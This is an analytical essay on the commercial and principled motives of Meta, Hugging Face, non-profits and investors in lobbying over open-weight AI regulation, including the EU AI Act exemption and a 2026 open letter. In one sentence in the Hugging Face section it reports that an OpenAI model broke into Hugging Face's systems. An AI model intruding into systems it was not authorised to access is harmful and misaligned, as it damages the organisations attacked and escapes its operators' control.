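The groups that asked lawmakers for lighter rules on open-weight models all had something to gain, though not always money. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is worth checking whether a group kept to its argument when its interest changed, or ever took a position against its own interest.

### Meta's case for open release

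Mark Zuckerberg made Meta's case in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. His strongest argument of principle, reproduced in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, was that open source would give more people access to AI and keep a few companies from holding all the power.

Zuckerberg said a major reason he backed open AI was his experience with Apple, which decides what Meta's apps may do on an iPhone, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. If developers everywhere built on Llama, no competitor could dictate terms to Meta in the same way. He added that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so a free release cost it no revenue. He also thought that releasing one model gave away little of a lead in such a competitive field.

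The Chinese financial journalist 吕 (2026) argued in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Llama's free weights also hurt Meta's rivals by reducing the premium closed developers could charge for subscriptions. Meta could afford to give the weights away because it relies on advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land.

### Meta's turn towards closed models

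Meta's position first showed signs of changing in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, would raise new safety concerns. He added that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*). Fortune (2025) took this as a hint that open releases might become rarer.

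In the same month, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to City AM's *Meta*. He also expected the EU's overreach to hold back frontier models in Europe and the companies that build on them. Meta had made a similar argument about start-ups in California. But none of these objections depends on whether a model's weights are public, and Mistral, which publishes weights, signed the code.

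In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls the company's first model without open weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would also include open-source models. Meta now offers developers access to its models through an API, a business Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta wasn't in.

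The newsletter article *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below comparable models, and that Zuckerberg explained that other labs' prices had "very high margins". So Meta was still trying to keep its rivals' AI prices down, but with a cheap service instead of free weights.

Meta resumed open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0. It also promised to release the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that superintelligence is safe only if it is so widely available that people and institutions can check one another. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to go on "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". In the essay, he promised only that Meta would release "some" open-source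 models.

In September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to publish its weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the model Meta had promised in August.

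### Wang's reasons and Zuckerberg's criticism

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, made the approach taken in the October releases a policy. Citing safety and capabilities, he said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). He added that Meta would keep releasing good open models, and that most of the world's AI will run on open models, which should be American.

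"Capabilities" could mean dangerous abilities or a commercial lead. Zuckerberg's August essay at least partly supports the second reading, because he wrote that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". In 2024 he had played down the advantage a company gives away by releasing a model.

The safety reason resembles the EU's reason for denying the exemption to systemic-risk models, that openness doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous. Meta can accept this and still oppose laws like SB 1047 if it thinks companies, not the state, should make the decision. As a check on himself, Zuckerberg proposed that Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them.

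Constantin overstates the conflict in writing that Zuckerberg had said close to the opposite of Wang five weeks earlier, when he told a podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. Zuckerberg was criticising labs that let nobody use their best models, whereas Meta did launch Muse Wonder, though without its weights. But his argument about the balance of power is harder to reconcile with the new policy. In 2024 he supported open release partly because customers of a closed model depend on its operator, which can raise the price, change the model or cut them off.

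Meta's position on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is less consistent. Zuckerberg wants the law to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But the licence for Muse Spark Open also applies its conditions to the model's outputs. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks this makes it legally unclear whether developers can safely train on those outputs.

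Start-ups had opposed SB 1047 largely because they feared that liability would make Meta close its models. Meta closed its leading model even though California's governor had vetoed the bill. The fear may still have been justified, since SB 1047 might have made Meta close more models, or close them sooner. But Meta's decision shows that the start-ups' supply of free models depended on its business plans at least as much as on the law.

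### Whether the EU exemption rewards the split

According to Constantin, the AI Act's exemption rewards this combination of a weaker open model and a stronger closed one. This is plausible because the exemption applies only below the systemic-risk tier. But the weaker model also needs a qualifying licence, and Muse Spark Open doesn't seem to have one.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. According to Lambert, a company that puts the model in its products must display "Built with Muse" and follow an acceptable use policy, and it needs a separate licence from Meta if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. The European Commission's guidelines disqualify licences from the open-source exemption if they require a further licence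 above a certain number of users, and a revenue limit works in much the same way.

| Model | Date | Weights | Licence | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Public | Meta's own, with a user limit | No, because of its licence and its compute |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Public | Meta's own, excluding users based in the EU | No, because of its licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | None for the weights | No |
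| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Public | Apache 2.0 | Probably |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | None for the weights | No |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Public | Meta's own, with a revenue limit | No, because of its licence |

Compute matters less here. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb it would reach the EU threshold at:

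10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^13 tokens

That is 40 trillion tokens. Meta did not give a figure for the training data in its announcement, so the model could be above or below the threshold. With this licence, it gets no exemption in either case.

Glimmer would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, far more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model, whose training doesn't count towards Glimmer's total. Glimmer therefore probably qualifies for the open-source exemption, which exempts Meta from preparing a technical file and documentation for downstream firms. Meta might also not have to appoint an EU representative, but that would make little difference to a company with a large office in Dublin.

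The exemption is a small reward, and Meta gave it up for the more important of its two open models. If the exemption had been the reason for the split, Meta would presumably have released Muse Spark Open under Apache 2.0 as well. It apparently cared more about the revenue limit. Lambert notes that other open-weight developers use such limits to get a share of what hosting companies earn from their models.

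Article 55 is a more likely source of legal pressure, because providers can meet the article's duty to reduce risks more easily with a closed model. That duty, which belongs to the Act's stricter tier, gives Meta a reason to keep its strongest model closed, and would do so even if the Act had no open-source exemption. Wang didn't mention EU law among his reasons, however, and OpenAI and Google had kept their leading models closed long before the Act applied to them.

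### Hugging Face

Hugging Face gains from almost any downloadable model, whoever made it. Developers come to its site for the files, use its free software to run them, and may then pay for its hosting. When Meta released Glimmer, Hugging Face supported it from the first day in its software and in Inference Endpoints, its paid hosting service (Hugging Face, 2026). In its post, the company welcomed the model as the work of "the OGs of open source LLMs", although most of Meta's earlier licences would fail the usual tests of open source.

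This may help explain why, in 2024, Hugging Face and its partners found California's definition of an open-source model too narrow. A broader definition would have covered more of the models on Hugging Face's site. But in the 2023 joint paper, the company also agreed that open foundation models should have documentation and a summary of copyrighted training data, even though each new requirement makes people a little less likely to upload models.

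Its strongest argument is that people who defend computer systems need models they can run themselves. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used a Chinese open-weight model to help fight off the attack, according to *Meta pushes for looser AI rules as it launches smaller, customizable model* (Wilson, 2026). A defender may have to show a model malicious code and confidential logs, which a closed service might refuse to process and which the defender might not want to send to another company. One incident can't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers, but it is a real example of a benefit that backers had mostly described in theory.

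Hugging Face has made fairly consistent requests in Brussels and Sacramento. It asked lawmakers to fit each developer's duties to what that developer can do, and it didn't ask them to leave powerful open models unregulated.

### Non-profit advocates

EleutherAI, Mozilla, Open Future and similar groups have less money at stake. They want researchers to be able to study and share models, and they want rules that a volunteer project without lawyers can follow. Their best argument is that a duty only a company can meet may end a volunteer project without making it safer, and outsiders would then lose one of the few models whose training they can examine in full.

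Open Future is the clearest case of a group arguing against its apparent interest. It had campaigned for open developers, but it criticised the exemption they received in December 2023 because the rule would let open models be less well documented than closed ones.

The advocates have since divided somewhat, at least in what they sign. In July 2026 many companies signed an open letter defending open weights. Three of the six signatories of the 2023 joint paper, Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI, also signed the letter, as did Mozilla, according to the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The other three, Open Future, Creative Commons and LAION, are not on the list, and neither is the Open Source Initiative. Open Future and LAION are European and the letter was about American leadership, so their absence isn't evidence that they disagreed.

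The 2026 letter fits awkwardly with EleutherAI's earlier arguments. Its signatories compared open weights with open-source software, which had "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". In 虎嗅网's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentator objected that nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code, so the signatories were really defending the ability to test a model. EleutherAI and its partners had made nearly the same point to EU lawmakers in 2023, but the letter doesn't ask developers to publish their training data or methods.

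It does ask the government to fund things the advocates need, such as computing power for researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools. A small non-profit could reasonably sign because of those requests and accept the rest.

### Investors

Venture investors depend on open weights because few start-ups can afford to train a large model. 吕 argues that government restrictions on open weights would force investors to put more money into each start-up and make it harder to sell their stakes later. The argument of principle is that open weights increase competition, because when anyone can build on a good model, small companies can challenge large ones and customers pay less.

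Andreessen Horowitz also invests in companies that make open models. It led Mistral's €385 million funding round, announced in December 2023 within days of the political deal on the AI Act, and took part in later rounds in 2024 and 2025. It therefore owned part of a leading open-weight developer when it wrote to Senator Wiener in August 2024. SB 1047 would not have covered any open-weight model that existed then, so Mistral stood to gain from the bill's defeat through its future models.

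The firm also invested in xAI, which kept its newest models closed. Addressing several of its complaints about SB 1047, such as that nobody can tell before training whether a model will be covered, would have helped closed developers just as much as open ones. Its public position on the bill suited its investments in both open and closed developers, so it is impossible to tell from the position alone how much was principle. The same is true of Y Combinator. Open Future rejected a concession that would have benefited it, but neither investor is on record as having done so.

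The competition argument still has some force, but it is strongest for models under licences like Apache 2.0. A start-up that builds on Muse Spark Open and grows to $240 million in annual revenue must negotiate with Meta, which may by then be a competitor. Investors who want start-ups to be independent of large tech companies have a reason to care about licence terms, which the July letter doesn't discuss.

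### The open letter of July 2026

By 2026 the campaign had moved to Washington, where the worry was new restrictions. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported that Chinese companies led in open-weight models and described growing speculation that the Trump administration would limit such models on national security grounds. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent such limits.

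On 24 July, Microsoft published a statement with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and the French company Mistral. They urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", leave room for distillation, and tie any protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They also conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They were asking the government not to create any duties, whereas in Brussels and California backers of open release had asked lawmakers to change particular ones.

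Three of the signatories are linked. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both signed, and so did the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group the two firms started in April 2025, according to 虎嗅网. Other signatories had a business interest in open models, since Nvidia sells the chips people run them on and Microsoft rents out the computers.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Apple did not sign the letter on the first day. 吕 concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were protecting the high prices of their closed models, on which their planned stock market listings depended. OpenAI soon signed too, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, which undercut this explanation for one of the two companies. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic or Apple.

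OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing. Both release smaller open-weight models, and nothing in the letter would force them to open their best ones. Anthropic had a principled reason not to sign, since, according to Wilson, it had warned that people could misuse open-weight systems for cyber or biological attacks. It also sells only closed models, so its principles match its commercial interests, as Andreessen Horowitz's do.

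### The White House plan and limits on Chinese models

In August 2026 open-weight developers seemed about to receive a broader exemption than the EU had given them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August that a White House framework for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models would not apply to open models. It cited three people familiar with the framework, which had not yet been published. The EU's exemption ends at the systemic-risk tier, but the reported plan had no such limit.

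However, the exemption would have spared developers very little, because the vetting was voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers could choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*.

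The plan came less than two weeks after the letter, but nothing in the reporting shows that the letter caused it. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. That would be a reason to exempt weak models, which a capability test could do without mentioning openness. A general exemption for open models would still apply if one caught up. Early testing also matters more for open models, because developers can still correct a closed model after release.

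The Trump administration was also considering limits aimed at Chinese models. Three days before the letter, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from American closed models and spoke of sanctions and making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to 虎嗅网. The site's commentator argued that if the government cut off cheap Chinese models, many American start-ups would have to turn to expensive closed ones. But American open-weight developers would gain protection from their strongest competitors, because such limits depend on a model's country of origin, not its openness.

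In his August essay, Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models, arguing that this would leave people with worse AI and concentrate power. This is the clearest case of Meta taking a position against its immediate commercial interest. Instead of restrictions, he asked for looser rules on training data and distillation, which would also benefit Meta.
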